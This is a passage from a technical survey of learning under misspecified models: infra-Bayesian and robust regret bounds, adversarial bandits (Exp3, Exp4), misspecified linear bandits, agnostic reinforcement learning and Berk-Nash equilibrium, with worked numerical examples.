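In the classical theory, where each situation has one correct label, the number of mistakes over $N$ rounds either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to $N$, depending on the hypothesis class. Kosoy proves that ambiguity adds exactly one more possibility, growth of order $\sqrt N$ up to logarithmic factors.

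In one class with this behaviour, both labels 0 and 1 are possible in every situation except one, where only 1 is possible. The learner does not know which situation is the exception. It can predict "0 or 1" until a situation has produced $\sqrt N$ ones and no zeros, and after that predict "1". It then makes at most $\sqrt N$ unnoticed mistakes in the exceptional situation. Elsewhere, an adversary needs $\sqrt N$ rounds to cause a single mistake, so it can cause at most $\sqrt N$ mistakes in $N$ rounds. With 10,000 rounds, the total is at most 200. Kosoy also shows a close link to an older problem called apple tasting, in which the learner sees the right answer only after predicting 1.

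### The decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy ask more generally what makes a class of hypotheses learnable at all. They build on the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary probabilistic models. The idea is that a good action should either yield high reward or provide information. Suppose the agent has a forecast $\bar M$ of what each action will produce. Under a given mix of actions, some models would produce almost the same data as the forecast, so the agent cannot rule them out. It looks for a mix that does well whichever of these models is true. The DEC is the largest regret possible under the best mix, among the models that mix cannot rule out.

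To measure how close two distributions are, the theory uses the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D_H^2(\mu,\nu)=\tfrac12\sum_y\big(\sqrt{\mu(y)}-\sqrt{\nu(y)}\big)^2$$

This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outcomes. With sets of distributions, Appel and Kosoy need a one-sided distance:

$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\ \min_{\nu\in\Phi}\ D(\mu,\nu)$$

The distance from $\Psi$ to $\Phi$ is zero when $\Psi$ lies inside $\Phi$. For example, the distance from the forecast $p=0.55$ to the hypothesis "$p$ is between 0.4 and 0.7" is zero, because data generated at 0.55 can never count against that hypothesis. The distance from the hypothesis to the forecast is about 0.11, because an environment that follows the hypothesis might produce data that the forecast does not fit.

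They also soften the cutoff between models that resemble the forecast and models that do not. Let $w$ give the hypotheses non-negative weights that add up to at most 1. The robust DEC for a forecast is

$$\min_{p}\ \max_{w}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[V_M-f^{\bar M}(a)\big]\ :\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}$$

where $p$ is the agent's mix of actions, and both averages are over $M$ weighted by $w$ and $a$ drawn from $p$. A hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance can still have weight ½, so it contributes half its regret.

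Suppose the agent in the two-arm example considers a wide hypothesis, "$p$ is between 0.4 and 0.7", and a narrow one, "$p$ is between 0.6 and 0.7", while its forecast is $p=0.45$. On this forecast, pulling the uncertain arm costs 0.05 a round. But if the narrow hypothesis is true, an agent that stays on the safe arm misses a guaranteed gain of 0.1. With $\varepsilon^2=0.001$, the remaining regret is:

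| Probability of pulling the uncertain arm | Largest remaining regret per round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.42 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.059 |

An agent must sometimes pull the uncertain arm to test the narrow hypothesis, but if it always pulls that arm, it loses reward gathering more evidence than it needs. The best mix pulls the arm 42% of the time. The DEC of the whole class is its value for the worst possible forecast.

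### Forecasts from a prediction market

The agent also needs a source of forecasts. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm runs an imaginary prediction market with one bettor for each hypothesis. In each round, the algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor gains on average when its hypothesis is true and the forecast is inconsistent with it.

Suppose the forecast for the uncertain arm is 0.5 and one bettor backs the narrow hypothesis. This bettor's wealth rises by about 10% after a success and falls by about 10% after a failure. At the forecast's odds this is a fair bet, but if $p$ is really 0.6, the bettor's wealth grows by about 1.5% a round in the long run. It cannot do so forever, because no bettor can own more than all the wealth in the market. The forecast must therefore move towards the true hypothesis. With $|\mathcal H|$ hypotheses,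 the expected squared distances between forecast and true hypothesis, added up over all rounds, are at most

$$\beta=\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta=0.01$, this is about 12, however many rounds the agent plays.

A forecast can agree with a true hypothesis and still overestimate the reward. If an arm always gives a reward of 0.8 and the true hypothesis is that the reward is at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 fits the hypothesis. To correct this, the market includes a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever rewards fall short of the forecast. The total overestimate, $\alpha$, then grows only as $\sqrt T$.

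In each round, the agent takes the market's forecast, computes the mix of actions that minimises the DEC expression, and draws its action from that mix. It drops any hypothesis whose total distance from the forecasts has exceeded $\beta$. Its regret is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$$

For two hypotheses and $\delta=0.01$, the value $\varepsilon^2=0.001$ in the table corresponds to about 6,000 rounds.

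### Where the bounds meet, and where they do not

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound, but it does not match the upper one. Leaving aside the cost of estimation, the two compare as follows:

| DEC shrinks in proportion to | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | none |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

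The lower bound is much tighter for ordinary models. The robust bounds still agree on which classes are learnable, if "learnable" means that regret grows no faster than some power of $T$ with exponent below 1. If the DEC shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can learn the class in this sense. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power and good enough forecasts are available, the paper's algorithm can.

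For robust linear bandits, the new method improves Kosoy's bound, which grew with the square of the hypothesis space's dimension, to one that grows in proportion to the dimension. Appel and Kosoy also apply it to robust decision processes with episodes of $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions. Unlike most of the robust learners described earlier, the agent has no simulator or nominal environment to practise in. It learns from the real environment, and has to find out the sets of transition probabilities themselves. Over $T$ episodes, its regret is of order

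$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad H^2\,(SAT^2)^{1/3}$$

for the best earlier bound, in both cases up to logarithmic factors. One factor of $H$ in the earlier bound comes from a difference in assumptions, because Appel and Kosoy limit the total reward of an episode to about 1. After correcting for this, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$. With 10 states and 5 actions, that is 50 million episodes.

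The class of all robust decision processes is too large for the forecasting method, so in the proof the agent uses much simpler, partial hypotheses. For each state and step, such a hypothesis specifies a recommended action and a lower limit on the expected sum of that action's immediate reward and a value assigned to the next state. It does not constrain the results of any other action. Whenever a robust decision process is a true description, at least one of these simple hypotheses is also true, and low regret under that hypothesis implies low regret under the full description.

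The algorithm is not computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can also achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$. Such an algorithm exists for two-player games in which the learner sees its opponent's actions, but they consider that assumption unnatural when the opponent represents the unpredictable part of the world.

### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It represents beliefs as sets of a-measures and stores only the corner points of each set. The update never creates new corners, so the list of stored points does not grow.

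They first checked that the infra-Bayesian agent reduces to a Bayesian one when it has no ambiguity. They gave it a single a-measure with the same grid of success rates and the same uniform prior as an ordinary Bayesian agent. In four two-armed bandits with matched random seeds, the two agents made identical choices and had identical regret, as the theory requires.

In another experiment, an unknown process reset the success rates of two arms each round, keeping the first between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees a success rate of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one combination of the arms' lowest or highest rates. An agent certain that the rates are 0.7 and 0.4 pulls the first arm, whose true rate may be only 0.3. Pulling the second arm can lose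 up to 0.3 a round compared with pulling the arm with the higher true rate, while pulling the first can lose up to 0.5.

The comparison is weak evidence against Bayesian methods. As Aryal and colleagues concede, a uniform prior over the allowed region also picks the second arm, because that arm's average rate is 0.6 against 0.5. The experiment therefore shows an advantage only over a Bayesian with a badly chosen prior.

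The agent also learns nothing in this test. Even if the first arm pays more for a thousand rounds, the agent still pulls the second. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive so that it can lower the rate later. But the agent behaves this way because it has only one hypothesis. If it also considered "the first arm always pays with probability at least 0.6", an algorithm with low regret under both hypotheses would have to exploit the first arm for as long as the new hypothesis held. If an adversary then lowered the rate below 0.6, this would refute the hypothesis, and the regret bound limits how much the agent could lose before it switched back.

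### Can an agent compute all this?

Kosoy and Pathak found a special case with a polynomial-time algorithm. The arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, and the reward and the constraints are linear. Their simpler algorithm plays each arm for a block of $n$ rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome seen so far, and enlarges it when a new average falls outside. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least 40%, so only about $\log n$ of them can occur. A block with an enlargement may lose up to $n$ units of reward, and any other block loses about $\sqrt n$. Over $T$ rounds the total is roughly

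$$n\log n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}$$

which is of order $T^{2/3}$ when $n=T^{2/3}$. An improved version ends a block as soon as the outcomes stray too far from the ellipsoid, and this reduces the regret to order $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000 over a million rounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes.

Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard. One is to let the outcomes fill a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball. Excluding simplices is a serious restriction, because the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form one. Another generalisation is to let the arms fill a general polytope. In both cases the difficulty lies in planning: even an agent that knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find the arm with the best worst case, so any maxmin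 agent would have the same problem. Learning can also be hard when planning is easy, and Kosoy and Pathak construct such a case.

Exact Bayesian planning is also intractable, so designers use approximations such as Thompson sampling and ensembles. Infra-Bayesian methods have much less of a track record in practice. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, no changing state and few hypotheses.

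### Who chooses the hypotheses?

The regret guarantee requires at least one hypothesis to be true, which is a weaker form of realizability. A designer can always meet this requirement by including the hypothesis "anything can happen", but that hypothesis guarantees only the reward that the agent could secure in the worst imaginable world. For a more useful guarantee, the designer must think of a stronger hypothesis that is also true.

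The approach still has an advantage over a Bayesian model class. If a strong hypothesis is false, the agent keeps the guarantee of the best true hypothesis, whereas a Bayesian agent whose models are all false may have no guarantee. However, adding weaker hypotheses is safe only if the enlarged class remains learnable, and Kosoy's half-ball example shows that even a simple family of inequalities may not be learnable in practice. The case in which no hypothesis is true remains open in ambiguous online learning, and Kosoy reports that early attempts suggest the classical methods do not carry over.

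### Is the agent too pessimistic?

Appel and Kosoy respond to the charge of pessimism by arguing that a low-regret agent exploits an environment that isn't hostile. The worst case applies only within the true hypotheses, and the agent's reward has to be at least close to the worst-case reward under the most favourable of them.

How much this helps depends on what the hypotheses can express. Suppose the uncertain arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 in most rounds but 0.45 in one round out of 25, at unpredictable times, so its average reward is 0.69. A true hypothesis that applies to every single round can guarantee at most 0.45 from this arm. The benchmark is therefore the safe arm's 0.5, and an agent that always plays the safe arm meets it. A designer could add hypotheses about longer periods, for example by treating 100 rounds as one decision, much as Appel and Kosoy treat an episode.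 With only two arms, though, Exp3 would average close to 0.69 a round without any hypotheses about the environment, because its benchmark is the best fixed arm.

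## The agnostic view: compete with the best policy, whatever the world is

The agnostic view holds that an agent's guarantee should not depend on any model being right. The Exp3 algorithm is a standard example. The designer picks a class of policies as a benchmark and proves that the agent will earn nearly as much reward as the best policy in the class. Anyone can check the proof without knowing anything about the environment.

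### Adversarial bandits and Exp3

In an adversarial bandit, an adversary sets every arm's reward in every round, and the agent is compared with the best single arm over the same rounds. To keep regret low, the agent has to randomise. Suppose the adversary in the two-arm example can predict each pull, and sets $p$ to 0.4 when the agent is about to pull the uncertain arm and to 0.7 otherwise. An agent that alternates between the arms averages 0.45 a round, while the uncertain arm averages 0.55. Against this adversary, every predictable agent earns at least 0.067 a round less than the better arm.

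Exp3 is short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation". *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, describes it in terms of losses. If the loss is 1 minus the reward, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Every arm starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, the agent pulls arm $i$ with probability $q_i$, which is the arm's share of the total weight.
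3. It estimates the pulled arm's loss as $\hat\ell_i=\ell_i/q_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss it observed, and every other arm's loss as 0.
4. It multiplies each arm's weight by $e^{-\eta\hat\ell_i}$, where $\eta$ is a fixed step size.

Dividing by $q_i$ makes the estimates correct on average, even though the agent sees only the loss of the arm it chooses. It sees arm $i$'s loss with probability $q_i$, so the average estimate is $q_i\cdot\ell_i/q_i=\ell_i$.

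Here are four rounds of the two-arm example, with $\eta=0.083$, the recommended value for a game of 100 rounds:

| Round | Chance of pulling the uncertain arm | Adversary's $p$ | Pull and result | Estimated loss | New weights (safe, uncertain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.4 | uncertain, fails | 2.00 | 1.000, 0.847 |
| 2 | 0.458 | 0.7 | safe, fails | 1.85 | 0.857, 0.847 |
| 3 | 0.497 | 0.7 | uncertain, succeeds | 0 | 0.857, 0.847 |
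| 4 | 0.497 | 0.4 | safe, fails | 1.99 | 0.727, 0.847 |

In round 5, the agent pulls the uncertain arm with probability 0.538. A failure reduces an arm's weight more when the agent rarely pulls that arm. If that probability were 0.1, one failure would give an estimated loss of 10 and more than halve the arm's weight.

The proof of the regret bound follows the total weight of the arms. In each round, its logarithm falls by at least

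$$\eta\sum_i q_i\hat\ell_i-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i q_i\hat\ell_i^{\,2}$$

The first sum is, on average, the agent's expected loss. The second averages at most $K$, the number of arms, because arm $i$ contributes $q_i(\ell_i/q_i)^2$ with probability $q_i$, which averages $\ell_i^2\le 1$. The total weight starts at $K$ and can never fall below the weight of the best arm, whose logarithm is $-\eta$ times that arm's total estimated loss. Over $T$ rounds, these facts together give

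$$\text{Regret}(T)\le\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta KT}{2}=\sqrt{2\,TK\ln K}\quad\text{when}\quad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{KT}}$$

For two arms, this is at most 17 units of reward over 100 rounds and 167 over 10,000, or 0.017 a round.

An agent that saw every arm's result would avoid a factor of $\sqrt K$, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. Setting the probabilities differently removes the logarithm, according to *Online Learning* (2019). The bound also holds only on average over the agent's own random draws. At a pull probability of 0.01, a single failure gives an estimated loss of 100, and *Explore no more* (2015) explains that such swings are too large for a guarantee that holds with high probability. The paper adds a small constant to the probability before dividing, which makes the estimates slightly too low on average but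 much steadier.

### A better benchmark costs more regret

The best single arm can be a poor benchmark. In the earlier drift example, $p$ falls from 0.7 to 0.4 over 3,000 rounds and then stays there. Over 10,000 rounds, the safe arm earns 5,000 and the uncertain arm 4,450, but an agent that switches from the uncertain arm to the safe one at round 2,000 earns 5,200.

A variant called Exp4 gives weights to policies instead of arms. Each policy recommends an arm, and the agent pulls each arm with probability equal to the share of the total weight held by the policies that recommend it. The same proof bounds the regret against the best of $N$ policies by $\sqrt{2TK\ln N}$. The class can include policies that pull the uncertain arm until some round and the safe arm from then on.

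| Benchmark class | Best policy earns | Regret at most | Agent guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two fixed arms | 5,000 | 167 | 4,833 |
| 11 policies, switching at multiples of 1,000 | 5,200 | 310 | 4,890 |
| 10,001 policies, switching at any round | 5,200 | 607 | 4,593 |

The middle policy class gives the best guarantee here. A larger class can contain a better policy, but it raises the regret bound, and a designer cannot tell which effect will be larger without some idea of how the world behaves. The bound grows only with the logarithm of $N$, however, because each pull tests every policy that recommends that arm.

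### A model that is slightly wrong

Neither algorithm is much use to a shop that chooses which of a million products to recommend, since $K$ is then a million. The agent has to generalise from products it has tried to those it has not, which requires a model. A compromise is to assume that the model is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$.

In a linear bandit, each action has a list $a$ of $d$ numerical features, and the model predicts a reward of $a\cdot\theta$ for some unknown $\theta$. With misspecification $\varepsilon$, some $\theta$ predicts every action's mean reward to within $\varepsilon$. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that the agent often can't find an action within about $\varepsilon$ of the best. They studied decision processes with $H$ steps in which a linear model predicts the value of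 every policy with an error of order $\sqrt{H/d}$. Finding a good policy can still take a number of episodes exponential in $H$, even if the agent knows every transition but not the rewards.

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) reduces the argument to a single step. In a space with many dimensions, a huge number of directions can be almost perpendicular. With about 11,000 features, a million actions can have feature vectors of length 1 whose inner products with each other are all between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose the action with feature vector $a^*$ gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The model $\theta=a^*$ predicts 1 for that action and between −0.1 and 0.1 for the others, so its error is at most 0.1 for every action. But any of the million actions could be the one with the reward, and the agent needs about 500,000 trials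 on average to find it.

The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from small errors that add up. Suppose there are $d=100$ features and the agent measures 100 actions, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. If each measurement is too high by $\varepsilon$, so is each component of the agent's estimate of $\theta$. Its prediction for an action whose features are all 0.1 is then too high by $100\times 0.1\,\varepsilon=10\,\varepsilon=\varepsilon\sqrt d$. The agent could measure that action too, but it can't measure all $2^{100}$ actions whose features are each 0.1 or −0.1.

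Lattimore and colleagues also proved that the damage need not be much worse than this. Their agent measures a small set of actions chosen so that no prediction depends too heavily on the measurements. With 1,000 features, fewer than 8,000 noiseless trials are enough to find an action within about $92\,\varepsilon$ of the best, but getting within $2\varepsilon$ takes more than $10^{13}$ trials in the worst case.

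With noisy rewards and $k$ actions, their regret bound over $T$ rounds is of order

$$\sqrt{dT\log(kT)}+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\log T$$

The second term grows in proportion to $T$, so more data does not remove it. With 100 features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent may lose 0.1 per round forever, ignoring constants and logarithms. When the agent plans over many steps with a simulator, the corresponding error is $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 times larger at $\gamma=0.9$.

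In ordinary prediction, where new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the average squared error is of order $d/n+\varepsilon^2$ after $n$ examples, with no factor of $d$ on the second term. A bandit agent is worse off because it seeks out the actions with the highest predicted rewards, and those may be the ones whose rewards the model overestimates. Adding features can therefore do harm even with unlimited data. Going from 100 features to 400 doubles $\sqrt d$, so it improves the guarantee only if it more than halves $\varepsilon$.

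### An agent that does not know ε

Earlier methods needed to know $\varepsilon$ to decide how much to explore. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's record. The paper's method builds on a rule that predicts each action's loss and gives most of the probability to the action with the lowest prediction. With two actions, the one with the higher predicted loss gets probability $1/(2+\gamma\,\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the predictions and $\gamma$ is a parameter of the rule, not a discount factor. If the gap is 0.05, this probability is 0.14 at $\gamma=100$ and 0.4 at $\gamma=10$.

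The agent should use a smaller $\gamma$ when its model is worse, but it can't measure how bad the model is. Foster and colleagues therefore run several copies of the rule with different settings and use a second bandit algorithm to learn which copy to follow. For linear models, the regret is of order $d\sqrt T\log T+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$, which matches the best possible bound for a known $\varepsilon$ up to logarithmic factors.

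They also replace the largest error over all contexts with the root-mean-square error over the contexts that occur. If the model is off by 0.5 in one context out of a hundred and exact in the rest, $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

Here the agent competes with the best policy of any kind, not just the best in a given class, as Exp4 does. This target is more ambitious, but a designer who doesn't know $\varepsilon$ can't say how close the agent will come to it. The problem is worse when the agent has to certify which actions are nearly best. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) finds that for this task, without a known limit on the model's error, using the features is no better than ignoring them.

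### When a wrong model does less harm

The factor $\sqrt d$ is a worst case, and recent work has looked for conditions under which it can be avoided. Maran and Szepesvári, in *Beyond Least Squares*, traced it to the Lebesgue constant, the largest factor by which a fitting procedure can magnify a small error in the data. This constant depends on the features and where the data come from.

Their *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to kernel methods, which fit smooth functions and have no fixed number of features. For a fixed data set and one input variable, the magnification grows only logarithmically if the kernel gives steadily less weight to higher frequencies and its frequency components satisfy a further condition. For an agent that collects its own data, they divide the range of inputs into regions, split any region that has gathered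 enough data, and fit each region separately, so that an error in one can't distort predictions in another. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the earlier bound for one common kernel with three inputs multiplied $\varepsilon$ by about 10 after 10,000 rounds and about 32 after a million. In the new bound, this factor grows only logarithmically. A loss of about $\varepsilon$ a round remains, and is in general unavoidable. They also construct kernels for which magnification on a fixed data set is as bad as the older bounds allow.

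Even that remaining loss can vanish for some kinds of model error. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) allows larger errors for worse actions and still obtains sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than $T$. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2026) identifies conditions under which standard algorithms achieve sublinear regret however large the error.

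In the two-arm example with $p=0.6$, suppose the model assumes that the uncertain arm pays exactly twice as much as the safe arm. The best fit is wrong by 0.13 on both arms, more than the 0.1 difference between their payoffs. But the fitted model ranks the uncertain arm first whatever mix of data the agent collects, so the agent soon settles on the better arm. Conditions of this kind depend on the true rewards, so a designer can rarely check them in advance.

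### Competing with a policy class over many steps

In a decision process, the natural agnostic target is a policy whose value is within some tolerance $\alpha$ of the best in a class $\Pi$. With Exp4, each pull tests every policy that recommends it, but an episode in a decision process tests only the policies that would have taken the same action at every step. If an agent picks left or right at random 20 times, its moves match a given policy in about one episode in a million. Importance weighting still gives unbiased estimates, but it multiplies the rewards of matching episodes by $2^{20}$.

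Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, start from a known lower bound. For some policy classes, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, any learner needs a number of samples of at least order

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\ |\Pi|,\ SA\}}{\alpha^2}$$

A different simple strategy nearly achieves each term: acting at random and reweighting, trying every policy separately, or learning the whole process state by state. All three are infeasible in large problems.

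Some policy classes are much easier. Suppose each policy takes action 1 in exactly one state and action 0 everywhere else. With 20 steps and a million possible states at each step, the class has 20 million policies, but none of them takes action 1 more than once in a run. The agent can estimate the value of all 20 million using data from 21 test policies, one that always takes action 0 and 20 that each take action 1 at a different step.

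Jia and colleagues turn this into a measure called spanning capacity, $\mathfrak C$, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in $\Pi$ can together reach at any one step, over all deterministic decision processes. In the example it is 21. The thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the size of the largest haystack in which an environment could hide a needle from the policy class. An agent with a simulator needs between order $\mathfrak C/\alpha^2$ and order $H\,\mathfrak C\log|\Pi|/\alpha^2$ samples.

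Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity is not enough. Jia and colleagues construct an environment with an enormous number of combination locks, each of which rewards one sequence of actions. Each episode starts the agent at a random lock, and it almost never sees the same one twice, so it can't find the combination by trial and error. An agent with a simulator can return to a lock and try another sequence.

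They show that learning becomes practical again if the class also has what they call a sunflower structure. In such a class, every run of every policy either looks like a run of one of a few core policies or passes through one of a few special states. The agent can estimate the first kind of run from the core policies' data and examine the special states separately.

### Simulators and resets

Spanning capacity is defined by the worst-case environment, and the real one may be easier. For example, some distribution of starting states may cover every state that the policies in the class reach. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) proved in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that even then, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with $H$, because the agent may be unable to find those states. This holds even if the agent has a full simulator and the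 class contains an optimal policy.

Giving the agent the starting states isn't enough either, if the class lacks an optimal policy. In their example, the agent starts in a good state with probability 1/4, in a decoy with probability 1/4 and in a bad state otherwise. The right sequence of actions always earns 1 from the good state, nothing from the decoy and a coin toss from the bad state, for an average of

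$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$$

Every other sequence also averages 1/2, so an algorithm can't tell from these runs which one is right. Both lower bounds apply to deterministic algorithms that return a policy from the class.

The two kinds of access together can solve the problem. An agent that can start from well-spread states and return to any state it has seen can tell good states from decoys by trying different actions from the same point. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of samples is then enough for Block decision processes, in which each observation comes from exactly one of a few hidden states. Their algorithm builds a small decision process that gives every policy in the class nearly the right value, though it need not resemble the real process in detail. A robot trained in simulation may have both kinds of access, but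 an agent that learns from patients or customers doesn't.

Assumptions about the policy class can replace special access. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, assume that whenever a policy is much worse than the best in the class, a small step towards some other policy in the class would improve it noticeably, so gradual improvement can't get stuck at a bad policy. If the class also contains all mixtures of its policies, the number of samples needed is polynomial and does not depend on the number of states. One of their methods keeps at most two policies in memory, which matters when each is a large neural network. They measured how well the condition holds in several standard test environments and found reasonable values. But the condition depends on the environment as well as the class, so the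 guarantee doesn't hold in every environment.

### When the benchmark is bad

Low regret doesn't show that the benchmark is good. Suppose the designer of the two-arm agent uses a class in which every policy pulls the uncertain arm at least half the time. If $p$ stays at 0.4, the best of them earns 0.45 a round, and an agent that earns 0.44 has almost no regret, although the safe arm yields 0.5. The designer would notice this because the safe arm's value is known, but with a class of neural networks, nobody may know what a good policy could earn. The comparison also holds the adversary's choices fixed, which is misleading when the environment would have responded differently to another policy.

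Guarantees that allow for an error of $\varepsilon$ avoid a bad benchmark by comparing the learner with the true optimum, but most require the error to be small everywhere. A model that is accurate to 0.01 for all but one action in a thousand, and off by 0.5 for that one, has $\varepsilon=0.5$, which makes the bound useless. Foster and colleagues average the error over contexts, but they use the worst action in each context, so the average doesn't help if the bad action is always available. Li and Yang, in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, note that policy-based methods can work even when the approximation is very poor in places, provided the error is bounded in a suitable local sense.

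## What Bayesian learners do when every model is wrong

Many agents have no agnostic guarantee. They update their beliefs over a class of models by Bayes' rule, act on the result, and rely on some model in the class being close enough to the truth. This sometimes works, but an agent's actions determine what data it sees, so if its models are all wrong, it can get stuck on a bad action or switch between actions forever.

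### Data the agent does not influence

The statistician Robert Berk settled the simplest case in 1966. If the observations are independent and the agent's actions do not affect them, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo sketch a modern proof. By the law of large numbers, each model's average log-likelihood, relative to that of the truth, tends to minus its KL divergence. After $t$ observations, the weight of a model with divergence $K$, relative to that of the best model with divergence $K_{\min}$, has therefore shrunk by a factor of roughly

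$$e^{-t(K-K_{\min})}$$

This is why the agent with a fair coin and four wrong biases soon settled on 0.6.

The model that predicts best may not lead to the best decisions. Lanzani's gambler, for example, settled on the better-fitting of two wrong models and lost money indefinitely.

If two models fit equally well, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two biases, a 0.25 or 0.75 probability of heads. Each tail triples the odds in favour of 0.25, and each head divides them by three. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the agent favours one of the two biases by about $10^{47}$ to 1. But the difference returns to zero infinitely often, so the agent will eventually lose its near-certainty and later become just as sure of the other bias. The agent does not expect this, because its beliefs would converge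 with probability one if the coin's bias were either 0.25 or 0.75, the only values its prior allows.

### When actions decide what the agent sees

A firm that charges a high price observes demand only at that price, so a change of price can change which model fits its data best. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in a share $\sigma(a)$ of rounds. The best-fitting models are those that minimise

$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\mathrm{KL}(q_a\,\|\,q_{\theta,a})$$

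where $q_a$ is the true distribution of outcomes after action $a$ and $q_{\theta,a}$ is the distribution that model $\theta$ predicts. The shares form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief over these best-fitting models that makes every action the agent takes optimal. The concept comes from *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), also by Esponda and Pouzo. An older concept, self-confirming equilibrium, requires the agent's forecasts to be correct for the actions it takes. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium they only have to be the best its models can offer.

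Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. Mean sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist believes that mean sales at price $a$ are $\alpha-\beta a$, with $\alpha$ between 33 and 40 and $\beta$ between 3 and 3.5. The true means lie on the line $42-4a$, which is outside this class.

| Pricing so far | Best-fitting demand | Forecast revenue at price 2 | Forecast revenue at price 10 |
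|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | $40-3a$ | 68 | 100 |
| Always 10 | several lines, such as $35-3.3a$ | 57 | 20 |
| 10 in one period out of 36 | $40-3.33a$ | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| (True values) | $42-4a$ | 68 | 20 |

A monopolist who always charged 2 would come to believe that 10 was better, and one who always charged 10 would come to believe that 2 was better, so neither price alone is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 10 in 1/36 of periods and comes to believe that the two prices are equally good.

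The economist Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that the price in this kind of problem never settles. But the share of periods at each price converges to the equilibrium. The high price looks better whenever its share of periods is below 1/36, so that share rises when it is below 1/36 and falls when it is above.

The mistake costs the monopolist only about 2% of revenue, which averages 66.7 instead of 68. The fitted model predicts exactly this lower average, because fitting the slope makes the forecast errors cancel when weighted by price. A monopolist who checked only total revenue would find nothing wrong, even though sales at the high price average 2 and the model forecasts 6.7.

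### Which actions can last

If an agent's actions converge to a single action, that action must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) proves that the action must also meet a stronger condition. When several best-fitting models predict different outcomes for the action the agent is taking, the agent's beliefs swing between those models, as with the fair coin. The agent can settle on the action only if it stays optimal through every swing. The paper calls such an action a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium.

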